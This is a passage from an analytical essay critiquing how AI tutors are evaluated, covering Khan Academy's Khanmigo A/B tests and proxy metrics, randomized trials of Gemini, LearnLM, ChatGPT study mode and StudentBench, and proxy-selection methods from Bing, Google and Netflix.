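Next-item correctness could have settled the question, but the lack of a significant change is weak evidence that the new version had no effect. In Weatherholtz and colleagues' data from the 2024–25 school year, the tutor revealed the answer in about 15% of sustained conversations. If that rate still held, the new version would have prevented the tutor from revealing the answer in about 13 conversations out of 100. Even if each of those students became 10 percentage points more likely to get the next item right, the average would rise by only 1.3 percentage points. That is a relative gain of about 2%, which the experiments on prerequisites and recent attempts would usually have missed.

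The team called the switch to GPT-4.1 a "do no harm" test, meaning it would launch the newer model if it matched the old one. GPT-4.1 passed, and it also gave away answers far less often. (The interval for that reduction extends beyond 100%, an impossible value that can appear when researchers correct for labeling errors.) However, finding no significant change doesn't show that two models match. If the margin of error for next-item correctness was about 3%, the new model could have lowered it by 2% without the test detecting the drop. A stricter test would set a limit in advance, such as launching only if the interval excludes a loss of more than 1%.

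The reduction in answer-giving may still have helped students learn, even though next-item correctness didn't change. The Turkish trial suggests that freely available answers can harm learning, and the benefit of working something out may appear only after students have had time to forget.

The other two changes gave Khanmigo more information about the student. One told it how well the student had done on prerequisite skills and instructed it to suggest reviewing weak ones with a worked example. The estimated gain in next-item correctness was 2.74%, with an interval from 0.28% to 5.20%. The formula gives a 98.5% chance to win, which matches the post. Khan Academy has since included these reviews in the redesigned version it piloted with school districts.

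In the other, the team gave Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent attempts at the exercise. The interval runs from −0.42% to 7.16%, which includes zero, but the post lists the change under "What worked". The launch rule allows this. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so it excludes zero only if the chance to win is above 97.5%, while the rule requires only 95%. The paper's figures imply a chance of about 96%, although the post gives 97.5%. That seems a reasonable standard for adding a few lines to a prompt, because a mistake does little harm and the team can reverse it, but it is a weaker basis for telling schools that the change improved learning by 3.4%.

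Turns per conversation would have been a poor measure of cognitive engagement in these experiments. Shorter guidance increased turns but lowered engagement. When the team moved the math agent to GPT-4.1, turns fell by 3.5% while engagement rose by 19% and next-item correctness by 3.4%.

### What a rise in cognitive engagement is worth

Weatherholtz and colleagues built the engagement metric by having two experts label about 100 conversations as passive, active or constructive, compare their labels and refine the definitions. They then wrote instructions for a language model to label conversations the same way. On 344 conversations, the model agreed with one of the experts 87% to 94% of the time, depending on the level. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.69 to 0.80 between the model and that expert, slightly higher than the 0.67 to 0.76 between the two experts.

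The model is therefore about as consistent as a second expert, at least on conversations like those in the sample. But the researchers chose the sample to cover a wide range of behavior, and the expert classed about a fifth of the 344 conversations as constructive, compared with under 1% in ordinary use. Udeshi and colleagues adjust their experimental results for the model's known errors. By their count, it misses 17% of engaged conversations and wrongly counts 8% of the others as engaged. The adjustment could be wrong if these rates differ in ordinary use, or if a new version of the tutor changes how students write.

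In the larger of the two samples that Weatherholtz and colleagues analyzed, about 2,200 students got the next question on the same skill right 69% of the time after passive conversations, 75% after active ones and 81% after constructive ones. When they compared each student's results across conversation types, the advantage over passive conversations was 10 percentage points for constructive ones and 4 to 5 points for active ones.

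The 10-point figure is imprecise because it depends on only 503 constructive conversations, and the difference between constructive and active conversations was not significant. Students' alertness and continued help from the tutor could explain part of the advantage, and so could how often the tutor revealed the answer. It did so in 18% of passive conversations but only 7% of constructive ones, and the analysis doesn't adjust for this.

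Even if the differences were entirely causal, the gains in engagement would have little effect on next-item correctness. Khan Academy's metric counts a conversation as engaged if it is at least active. Because constructive conversations are rare, a rise in the metric mostly means that passive conversations have become active, and each such change would raise next-item correctness by 4 to 5 points. In the six districts that Weatherholtz and colleagues studied, about 22% of conversations were engaged. A 14% increase, the total gain that Udeshi and colleagues report, would bring the share to 25%. Three more engaged conversations per 100, at 4.5 points each, would raise average next-item correctness by about 0.14 points.

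By the same arithmetic, the 18% fall after the team shortened the math agent's guidance would mean a loss of about 0.18 points. On this evidence, the team was probably right to accept it. Cognitive engagement may still matter more for what students remember, but showing that would require a delayed test.

### One student, both versions

Khan Academy randomizes most experiments by conversation, so the same student may use the old version for one problem and the new version for the next. GrowthBook's *What I Learned from Khan Academy About A/B Testing AI* says this is because tutoring quality is a property of a conversation. Randomizing by conversation also makes the experiments more precise. If each student has ten conversations and outcomes within a student have a correlation of 0.2, randomizing by student would take about 2.8 times as many conversations to get the same precision.

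The drawback is that the experiment no longer has two groups of students to compare. After two weeks, a typical student has used both versions, so a later exam can't show which version teaches better. The same is true of any measure that builds up over time, such as the number of skills a student masters in a month.

A student's conversations can also affect each other. If the new version explains fractions better, the student brings that understanding to the next conversation, which may be with the old version. The old version then looks better than it is, and the experiment understates the improvement. A student who can't get an answer from a strict version may start another conversation and find a more lenient one. After launch, every conversation uses the strict version, and the student may give up or try harder to get around it.

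In *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference*, Offer-Westort and Dimmery (2021) measured how much this kind of mixing can distort results by comparing two Facebook experiments on video-player settings. When settings could vary between videos for the same user, the standard errors were about a third as large as when each user had one setting. But the estimated effects were about one and a half times as extreme, probably because the videos competed for the same bandwidth. The researchers recommend using the more precise design to screen many options, then testing the winner with each user on a single version. That advice applies to tutoring too, although the size of the bias doesn't carry over.

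Short experiments also miss how students adapt. Udeshi and colleagues say that when they make it harder to get answers out of Khanmigo, students quickly find new ways, and some of the improvement disappears after launch. The reductions from separate experiments therefore can't simply be combined. Besides the cuts of 85.5% and 96.7%, a third experiment reduced answer-giving by 55%. If all three reductions had lasted and compounded, Khanmigo would give away answers about 0.2% as often as before. The team instead says that the measure seesaws, with some of each gain remaining.

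Google measures such adaptation with a method described in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015). It keeps one group of users on a new version for months. Each day it also gives the new version to a fresh random sample of people who normally have the old one. Both groups see the same thing that day, so any difference in their behavior comes from the first group's earlier experience. Using this method, Google found that people's willingness to click on ads changed with the quality of the ads they had seen. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, although short experiments might have favored showing more.

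For Khanmigo, the comparison could show whether students who have used a stricter version for a month are better at getting answers out of it than students who are new to it. Hohnhold and colleagues also describe a simpler option, which is to give both groups the same version after the experiment and see whether they still differ. In tutoring, this could serve as a delayed test if students worked without the tutor during that period.

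Khan Academy could keep much of its precision by assigning a version of the tutor to each student for each skill. For example, a student might always have the new version for fractions and the old one for percentages. One unaided problem on each skill a week later would show which version had the more lasting effect, although the difference would be harder to detect if learning one skill helped with the other.

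### Which next items count

Khan Academy calls next-item correctness a direct measure of independent learning transfer. But as the comparison with the ASSISTments measure showed, a change to the tutor can affect which items count. When gains are around 3%, even a very small shift in which items count is enough to matter.

Suppose 100 students use the tutor, 40 of them try the next item alone, and 28 of those get it right, a rate of 70%. With a new version, one of the 12 who would have got it wrong asks for help again or leaves the exercise, so the rate rises to 28 of 39, or 71.8%. This relative gain of 2.6% is almost as large as the gain from the prerequisite information, though no student has learned more. The prerequisite change could plausibly have this effect, since a struggling student told to review an earlier skill may not return to the exercise.

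The reported margins of error suggest that most conversations are left out of the calculation. The experiment with recent attempts covered 608,000 conversations. If half had used each version and each had led to one unaided next item with a 70% success rate, the margin would have been about 0.3%. The actual margin was 3.8%, which would fit roughly 2,300 items per version, or less than 1% of the conversations. Other features of the analysis may have widened the margin, but if so few conversations were counted, the experiments provide little evidence about most students who open the tutor.

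The team could check for this problem with data it already has. For each version, it could report how many students attempt the next item alone and the number of unaided correct answers per 100 conversations, which stays at 28 in the example.

### Forty experiments and their winners

If 40 changes all did nothing, about two would still pass the 95% threshold on any one metric. Using two primary metrics gives each change another chance to pass by luck. GrowthBook warns that stopping an experiment early can also increase false positives. It offers corrections for multiple comparisons only in its frequentist analysis, which doesn't use "chance to win".

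One of Khan Academy's tests shows how hard it can be to count the attempts behind a successful result. The team gave Khanmigo the full log of the student's current session, hoping to improve next-item correctness, and found no measurable effect. It then put the log in plain text, added conversations from the previous 24 hours, and reported a 5.09% rise in cognitive engagement, with a 99.4% chance to win. The revised version may well be better, but this is weaker evidence than the same result from a single planned test, because it was a second attempt and the success was on a different metric.

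Launching only the changes that pass the threshold also makes their gains look larger than they are. Suppose every change truly raises next-item correctness by 1%, and each experiment is as precise as the one with recent attempts. About 13% of the changes would pass, and their estimated gains would average just over 4%, about four times the true gain.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, studied this problem at Meta using 167 experiments that the company had repeated with new samples. Their method pulls estimates toward zero, and pulls them further when an experiment is noisy and its estimate is small. On average, the adjusted estimates were about 21% closer to the repeat results than the original estimates were. Khan Academy could do something similar with its own past experiments.

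The bias also affects the total when a company adds up the gains from its successful experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) notes that simple estimates of cumulative returns can be severely biased for this reason, even with an unlimited number of experiments. Khan Academy's post describes a "six-percentage-point improvement", which seems to be the sum of the 2.7% and 3.4% gains in next-item correctness. If those are relative gains on a rate of 70%, they add up to about 4.3 percentage points, before correcting for selection.

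Udeshi and colleagues report cumulative improvements of 10% in next-item correctness and 14% in cognitive engagement. If they added up the gains from the winning experiments, these figures are probably too high. If they compared the metrics before and after the five months, a change in the mix of students could have affected the result. The team saw both primary metrics improve over Thanksgiving and Christmas, for instance, probably because students who practice during holidays are more motivated.

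Khan Academy could avoid both problems by keeping a small random group of students on the old version throughout. Comparing them with everyone else at the end would show the combined effect of all the changes, including those that students had learned to work around.

### The case for deciding this way

Khan Academy has no practical alternative to a proxy when it tests a single change to a prompt. If the change raised exam scores by 0.01 SD, a simple trial would need about 160,000 students in each group to detect it reliably, and the results would arrive after the team had replaced the prompt several times. Udeshi and colleagues say their intuitions about what will work are often wrong, so launching changes without experiments would probably be worse than relying on a proxy.

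Next-item correctness is also a sensible proxy. It leaves out assisted answers, so a tutor can't raise it simply by solving the next problem for the student, as the plain chat in the Turkish trial did during practice. A similar measure predicted post-test effects moderately well in the ASSISTments experiments, though only on the same day.

Khan Academy has used the additional metrics to stop some bad launches. Stirrup (2026), reporting for GrowthBook on a talk by Khan Academy's head of data, Kelli Hill, writes that the team removed the math agent to make Khanmigo faster. Waiting time fell, but math errors doubled, and the team restored the agent. It also rejected a switch to GPT-5 that saved time but reduced accuracy. The model that detects math errors misses about 41% of the conversations that contain one, but it can still reveal a doubling of errors.

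These strengths justify using the procedure to choose between prompts, but they don't show that dozens of chosen prompts together make a tutor that teaches more. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan acknowledges that the first version did not change learning as much as many at the organization had hoped. Testing all the changes together in one trial would be far more practical than running a trial of each. If their combined effect on exam scores were 0.03 SD, a trial that randomized individual students would need about 18,000 per group to detect it, and the site has about a million users a day.

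Khan Academy already randomizes by student when it makes large changes to the interface, so it could run such a trial. The redesigned Khanmigo would have been a good opportunity, because Khan Academy could have given it to a random half of schools a year early. Instead, Khan says all the organization's partner districts will use the new version this school year.

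## Trials that measure learning directly: Gemini, ChatGPT study mode and StudentBench

Khan Academy can finish an experiment in a week or two because it follows students only as far as the next item. Google, OpenAI and Handshake AI, part of a careers platform for students, have run slower trials in which students take a test without AI after the tutoring. These trials show whether students learned, and they can also be used to check quicker measures against the test results.

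### Gemini in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 math classrooms at 12 schools. The researchers randomly assigned about half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini app that mostly responds with questions instead of solutions. The others continued with ordinary lessons. Teachers in both groups attended the same training.

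For eight weeks, teachers were to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons, for a total of 12 hours. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class discussed it. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the math tests. Half the questions covered topics from those weeks, and the rest covered broader or earlier material.

After adjustment for starting scores, students in the Guided Learning classrooms scored 0.258 SD higher (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49, p = 0.029). The benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Without the adjustment, the estimate is 0.216 SD and its confidence interval includes zero. The adjustment is reasonable because the Guided Learning classrooms happened to start about 0.17 SD behind.

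The estimated effect was also much larger in grade 8 (about +0.35 SD) than in grade 7 (−0.08 SD). The grade 7 loss is statistically significant, but its interval is probably too narrow because that grade had only 16 classrooms. The average gain of 0.258 SD is therefore a poor guide for a school deciding whether to use Gemini in grade 7.

Google's public account, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This conversion assumes that students in low- and middle-income countries usually gain about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year. By the same conversion, the confidence interval runs from less than two and a half months to about three years.

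The trial tested Gemini as part of a package that also included paired work, devices and structured lessons. The researchers say the teachers' contribution was essential. A third group with the same devices and lesson structure but no AI would have shown how much Gemini added.

### Did use or better questions produce the gain?

Use was much higher than in most trials of educational software. Classrooms averaged about 15 hours, and 69% of students reached the 12 hours requested. The researchers report that students gained 0.016 SD per hour and that completing 12 hours raised scores by 0.38 SD. They conclude that students benefited more the more they used Guided Learning.

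Their method doesn't show that more hours of use led to more learning. It uses random assignment to estimate the effect of use, in effect dividing the overall effect by the difference in use between the groups. Dividing 0.258 by 15 hours gives about 0.017, and dividing it by 69% gives about 0.37. Both results would be the same even if classrooms with 20 hours had learned no more than classrooms with 10. The 0.38 SD figure also assumes that students who stopped just short of 12 hours gained nothing.

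Some classrooms used Gemini for more than 24 hours, although four 45-minute lessons a week for eight weeks come to only 24 hours. They must have either spent nearly all their math lessons on Gemini or added time. If they added time, some of the gain could have come from doing more math.

Students' questions changed too. Conversations aimed at building skills accounted for 68% of messages in the first week, 93% by the third and 92% in the last. Those aimed at getting a solution accounted for 25%, 3% and 6%. Ghahramani, who gives slightly different final figures, writes that the shift proves students wanted to understand how to reach the answers.

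A simpler explanation for part of the change may be that teachers got better at writing the starter prompts they gave students to type into Gemini. The researchers also couldn't match conversations to test scores, because students shared devices and different pairs used the same device. The trial therefore shows that high use and skill-building questions accompanied the gain, but not that either caused it. Randomly giving some classrooms better starter prompts would be a good test of the questions' effect.

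### LearnLM with a human tutor checking every message

*Teaching with Gemini* is one of several trials by the LearnLM team. An earlier one, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested LearnLM with 165 students at five UK schools on Eedi, a math platform. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, Eedi offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. It randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM supervised by a human tutor.

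| Correct answers after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on the next unit was 5.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4). The researchers calculate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better, just short of Khan Academy's 95% threshold for launching a change. The result is promising, but the advantage could still be due to chance.

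The table also shows how much an immediate measure can exaggerate a benefit. Human tutors beat written hints by 26 points when students retried the same question, but by only 4.5 points on the next unit. Both measures favored tutoring, so a team with only the retry results would have picked the right option. But it would have greatly overestimated the benefit if it had expected the 26 points to carry over.

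The result applies to LearnLM with a human checking every message. Tutors approved 74% of its messages unchanged. Their most common reason for editing the others was to adjust the pace, often because students were frustrated by repeated questions. Without those edits, more students might have given up. Like most of Khan Academy's experiments, the trial also randomized by conversation, so the benefit of one kind of tutor could carry over to a chat with the other.

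### OpenAI's study-mode trial

ChatGPT's study mode instructs the model to guide students through problems and check their understanding. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from a randomized trial with more than 300 college students. Two groups used different versions of study mode, and a third used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI overviews. Students had nominal 40-minute study sessions before exams in microeconomics and neuroscience.

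Students assigned to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, the estimated difference was positive but indistinguishable from zero, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time. OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for either result. If the three groups were equal in size, comparing 200 students with 100 would reliably detect only effects of about 0.34 SD or more, before any adjustment for earlier scores. The neuroscience result is therefore compatible with a worthwhile gain.

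OpenAI says the early results give it confidence that study mode's style of teaching can improve learning. But no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the gain in microeconomics could have come from having access to any chatbot. A comparison with ordinary ChatGPT matters because, in the Turkish trial, two tools built on the same model had different effects on the exam.

Contractor and Reyes describe a trial at the University of Nottingham that came closer to making it. The researchers randomly assigned 572 students to study Esperanto with web browsing only, unrestricted ChatGPT, or ChatGPT plus brief advice on using it to learn. On an unaided exam, students with unrestricted ChatGPT scored 0.04 SD above the browsing group, and those who also got advice scored 0.12 SD below it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 190 students per group, the trial could easily have missed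 a gain of 0.1 SD. Advice to students may also work less well than instructions built into the tool.

### A broader measure, and who should design it

OpenAI argues that studies of AI and learning rely too heavily on short-term test scores. A student may remember more a week later but become less persistent or less able to work without direction, and a single exam would not show this. Countries and schools also want different things from education. To address these problems, OpenAI is developing a Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative.

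The suite has several layers:

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Interaction classifiers | Where learning seems to occur in a conversation, and features such as engagement and error correction |
| Quality graders | Whether the student achieved the objective and the conversation followed good teaching principles |
| Longitudinal graders | How a student's engagement, persistence and study strategies change over time |
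| Standardized measures | Critical thinking, creativity, memory and similar abilities, using tests developed by third parties |

Schools can add exam scores and classroom observations where they have them. OpenAI also plans to use the results to improve its models.

OpenAI is right that exams miss important outcomes, as Angrist and colleagues' comparison with school surveys showed. That is a reason to measure other outcomes as well as exam scores. Most of the suite's measures are intermediate, so researchers would still need to check whether improving them leads to better results later.

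A developer that designs the measure of its own success also has a conflict of interest. OpenAI's definition of "productive engagement", for example, includes how often students have educational interactions with the model. A student who understands a topic quickly and closes ChatGPT could score lower than one who keeps coming back, and the company benefits from repeat use. Similarly, if OpenAI instructs the model to follow certain teaching principles and its quality graders then score conversations partly on those principles, the scores can rise even if students learn nothing more.

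The third-party tests and academic partners reduce this risk, but OpenAI could reduce it further by letting outsiders choose the main outcome before a trial starts. Google did something close to this in Sierra Leone by hiring Oxford MeasurEd, whose staff scored the tests without knowing which classrooms had used Gemini. A developer's graders would still be useful for finding a tutor's weaknesses.

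OpenAI and its partners are validating the suite in Estonia with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. The March 2026 announcement describes this study but gives no results. The students are part of a national program called AI Leap. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, OpenAI and University of Tartu researchers also collaborated on the program's learning application, so the people evaluating the application are not entirely separate from the people building it.

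Reports of the program's popularity show demand, but they can't replace the missing evidence on learning. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in Estonia's newspaper for teachers, Õpetajate Leht, reports that 95% of nearly 800 teachers in a program survey used AI at work. In *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), from the same newspaper, the program's director says he knows of no vocational school that doesn't want to join.

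A trial that compared one version of the tutor with no tutor would provide only one pair of effects for validating the graders, even with 20,000 students. Testing many versions would be much more informative.

### StudentBench: 13 AI tutors and one hour

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that design. It tested AI and human tutors with 2,383 adults practicing for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Participants took a 27-question test in math or verbal reasoning, spent an hour with a tutor, then took another test with different questions. A control group watched unrelated videos instead of working with a tutor. Everyone spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes on the first test.

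Each section of the exam had 13 AI tutors, mostly different models with the same instructions. The platform randomly assigned each new participant to one of the available tutors with the fewest participants so far. This kept the groups similar in size, but new models were added during the study, so some comparisons mix differences between tutors with differences between earlier and later participants.

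After adjustment for starting scores, participants with AI tutors gained 6.2 percentage points more than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). Those with human tutors gained 7.0 points more (3.9 to 10.2). No group practiced without a tutor, so some of these gains may have come from spending an hour on GRE problems rather than from the tutoring.

The researchers compared AI with human tutors using an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a set margin, here 0.25 SD, or 4.1 percentage points. AI tutoring was 0.6 points behind human tutoring, with a 90% interval from 2.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead. The interval is within the margin, so the result met the criterion for equivalence (p = 0.015).

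The 4.1-point margin is generous, because it is more than half of what human tutoring added over the control condition. The interval is more reassuring, but it is hard to know how far to trust it. Only 140 sessions had a human tutor, and 102 of them were linked through shared tutors or repeat participants, so the estimate of uncertainty rests on about as much information as two or three independent observations would provide. Equivalence held when the researchers removed repeat participants, but not in a simpler analysis that ignored starting scores and examined each section separately.

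AI also failed the equivalence test in the verbal section, where it was 2.2 points behind. So the evidence that AI matched human tutors is fairly good for math but weak for verbal reasoning.

The researchers also excluded 186 AI sessions in which participants had barely used the tutor, so the comparison was not strictly intention-to-treat. The share excluded for this reason ranged from 3% to 15% across tutors. Restoring nearly all of these sessions changed the overall difference between AI and human tutoring by less than 0.2 points.

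### Did experts' ratings predict learning?

Ratings of teaching quality are attractive proxies for learning because a developer can get them without waiting for students to learn. For StudentBench, 51 experienced GRE tutors made 2,028 comparisons between pairs of AI lesson plans, without knowing which model wrote each plan. Their ratings clearly separated most of the models, but the learning gains did not. The 12 AI tutors tested in both sections averaged gains of 12.1 to 16.0 points, and the differences could easily be chance (p = 0.755).

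Experts rated Anthropic's Opus models highly. Opus 4.8 with extra reasoning had the largest average gain of the 12, but Opus 5 came tenth. Northcutt and colleagues do not report testing whether the lesson-plan ratings predicted learning, and they caution that their ratings don't measure how much students learned.

They also scored conversations by how often tutors did six things, such as ask for explanations or check reasoning. Across the 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation between these scores and learning gains, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.01. Human tutors had the lowest conversation score, yet their students gained more than the students of nine of the AI tutors. That comparison is less fair because the human tutors spoke over video and the AI tutors typed.

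These results don't prove that the ratings are useless, because each tutor had only about 160 participants. If all 12 tutors had taught equally well, chance alone would have produced nearly as much variation in average gains as the study found, and even a perfect rating can't predict chance differences. Reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two tutors would take roughly 1,000 participants for each. A developer can use expert ratings to improve lesson plans, but these results give no basis for assuming that the tutor with the best-rated plans will teach students the most.

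Models whose practice problems experts preferred also tended to have fewer answers disputed by students. The expert ratings are therefore useful for catching errors, even if they reveal little about learning.

StudentBench also shows that a measure can predict which students learn more without predicting whether a change to the tutor will increase learning. In the math sessions, participants who sent more messages solved more practice problems correctly, and those who solved more problems gained more on the test. Tutors that replied faster received more messages, but across the 12 tutors, the rank correlation between reply time and learning gain was −0.01. GPT-5.4 mini replied in about 2 seconds and its students gained 13.0 points, while GPT-5.5 Pro took 31 seconds and its students gained 15.7. Twelve tutors are too few to rule out a benefit from speed, but the results do show that an increase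 in messages isn't enough evidence of more learning.

### What the trials cost, and whether the models were still current

| Trial | Students | Tutoring | Trial and publication dates | Model when results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 | About 15 hours over eight weeks | October–December 2025; May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro; Google already had newer 3.1 models |
| Eedi | 165 | Short chats over about two months | May–June 2025; December 2025 | LearnLM, which Google had since built into Gemini |
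| Study mode | Over 300 | Nominal 40-minute sessions | 2025; March 2026 | Not named |
| StudentBench | 2,383 | One hour | Summer 2026; September 2026 | 13 AI tutors; newer models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 |

StudentBench was the fastest, but at $50 per session, payments to participants in the main analysis alone came to more than $120,000. The Sierra Leone trial needed devices, teacher training and a monitor at every school, and its results came out more than five months after the lessons ended.

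A trial can still be useful after its model is outdated. The researchers in Sierra Leone deliberately let Gemini update during the trial, because schools would experience the same thing. They were testing a way of teaching with AI, which may remain useful longer than any one model. The small differences between tutors in StudentBench also suggest that, with the same instructions and an hour of practice, switching models may not change learning much. The trial is less helpful for predicting the effect of new instructions or a new design, which can matter even when the model stays the same.

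Northcutt and colleagues defend testing students immediately by pointing out that longer studies would take more time and money while models keep changing. That is a good argument against waiting a year, but a short online follow-up test would have added only a week.

Another way to save money is to use exams that students already take. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measured learning mostly with supervised, in-person exams on paper. Compared with earlier results for the same courses, scores rose by 0.32 SD more in classes with AI tools designed by their instructors than in control classes (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). A developer could also use existing exams to test the combined effect of a year's changes to a tutor.

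## Choosing a proxy from past experiments: Bing and later methods

In an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Two of the company's main measures of success rose, distinct queries per user by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30% (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*).

People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. Ads also looked more relevant next to bad results, so people clicked on them more. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money at first but gradually drives customers to competitors.

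To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't show which version is better in an experiment, because the company decides how many people see each one. Queries per session are ambiguous, because more can mean people are struggling and fewer can mean they have given up. Sessions per user are easier to interpret, because satisfied people come back more often, and Bing made this measure a key part of how it judges experiments.

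Suppose people normally visit 10 times a month and make 2 queries each time. With worse search results, they make 2.6 queries per visit but visit only 9 times. Queries per user rise from 20 to 23.4, while sessions per user fall by 10%.

The same split would be useful for a tutor, because a confusing explanation can increase the number of messages in a conversation. But return visits are a weaker sign of quality in tutoring than in search. Students may come back because a teacher requires it, or because the tutor does their homework.

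### Learning from past experiments

Bing's team chose sessions per user by reasoning about why people use a search engine. A company that has run many experiments can also check which quick measures moved together with the long-term outcome. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this at Google, in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

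quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and those on the outcome. The noise variance is the square of the standard error in the new experiment. A proxy can therefore be poor because it is weakly related to the outcome, or because the experiment can't measure it precisely.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. In the invented example below, a short quiz is closely related to later learning but noisy. In a small experiment, its noise variance is 8 times the variance of its true effects, compared with 0.5 times for next-item correctness.

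| Proxy | r | Quality, small experiment | Quality, experiment 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short quiz | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Next-item correctness | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The team should use next-item correctness in the small experiment and the quiz in the large one. Schmucker and colleagues faced the same tradeoff in the science courses, where a less relevant but more precise measure often led to better choices.

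Tripuraneni and colleagues also combine several proxies, with weights that change with the size of the experiment. They tested this on 307 experiments from a recommendation system, using three metrics that experts had picked. On experiments left out of the fitting, the combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric and 0.28 for an earlier method of combining them.

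A quality of 0.30 is still low. If effects are roughly normal and centered on zero, the measured proxy effect and the true long-term effect would have the same sign only about 60% of the time. Many of the errors would involve changes that hardly matter, but a team should not treat every small rise in the combined metric as an improvement.

Netflix has also used past experiments to choose a proxy. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* describes how it compared a new proxy with its old one on 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled those it expected to run. Netflix then adopted the new proxy and had computed it for 257 tests by early 2025.

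Sometimes the long-term outcome is available but too noisy to rely on. Netflix can see whether members are still subscribed when an experiment ends, but most changes affect retention too little to detect. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) recommends a weighted average of the proxy and the outcome, with more weight on the outcome as the experiment gets larger. In one simulated setup, the true effects on the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of 0.8. If we measure each effect in SDs of its true values, the formula gives the proxy 99% of the weight with 1,000 users per group and 56% with 20,000.

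For a tutoring company, this suggests that a delayed test is worth including even when it is too noisy to rely on alone. It also suggests that when the two measures disagree, the test should count for more the larger the trial is.

### Noise that both measures share

To use these methods, a team needs the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, but past experiments provide only estimates of those effects. Both estimates usually come from the same people, which can make them correlated even when the true effects are not.

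As in the ASSISTments experiments, a group that happens to contain stronger students will do better on both measures. So if a company tested 100 changes that did nothing, a plot of the 100 pairs of estimated effects would still slope upward.

In general, the covariance (a measure of how far two quantities vary together) has two parts:

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of noise

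Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, and the noise has twice their variance and a correlation of 0.7. If the true effects have a variance of 1, the estimated effects have a covariance of 0.2 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.6 and a variance of 1 + 2 = 3. Their correlation is therefore 1.6/3, or 0.53, which makes a weak proxy look fairly good. In the Google experiments, the noise in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome.

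Noise can also make the relationship look weaker than it is. If the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, the correlation in this example would be 0.2/3, or about 0.07, and a team might discard a useful proxy.

A company can estimate the noise from individual users. Among people who all had the same version, differences can't come from the change being tested. The company can measure how the proxy and the outcome vary together among those people, calculate how much noise this would produce in an experiment of a given size, and subtract it. In the simulated example, the covariance becomes 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, the variance becomes 3 − 2 = 1, and the correlation returns to 0.2.

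Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) developed several versions of this correction at Netflix, in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*. One pairs each user's result with the effect estimated from everyone else in the experiment, so that the same person's random variation doesn't affect both.

They show the size of the problem with 96 comparisons from real experiments. When they kept only one million users per experiment, the line relating the long-term metric to the short-term one was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Their correction typically removed about 63% of the bias in the covariance. But they measured that bias against a corrected estimate from the full experiments, so the check partly depends on the method being valid.

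Running more experiments of the same size doesn't remove the bias, because each one adds the same kind of noise. The bias can even hide a harmful relationship. Clickbait, for example, can raise clicks while lowering purchases. But people who click more may also buy more, and in small experiments this positive correlation across people can outweigh the negative correlation between the effects on clicks and purchases.

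### From a higher proxy to the chance of more learning

Once a tutoring company has the corrected figures, it can estimate what a new result means for learning. Suppose that across its past changes, true effects on a proxy have an SD of 2 percentage points, true effects on a delayed test have an SD of 0.02 (in SDs of test scores), and the correlation between them is 0.5. A new change raises the proxy by an estimated 3 points, with a standard error of 1.5.

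If the company ignores its past experiments, as Khan Academy's "chance to win" calculation does by default, it gets a probability of Φ(3/1.5), or about 98%, that the proxy rose. The company needs three more steps to find the probability that learning rose.

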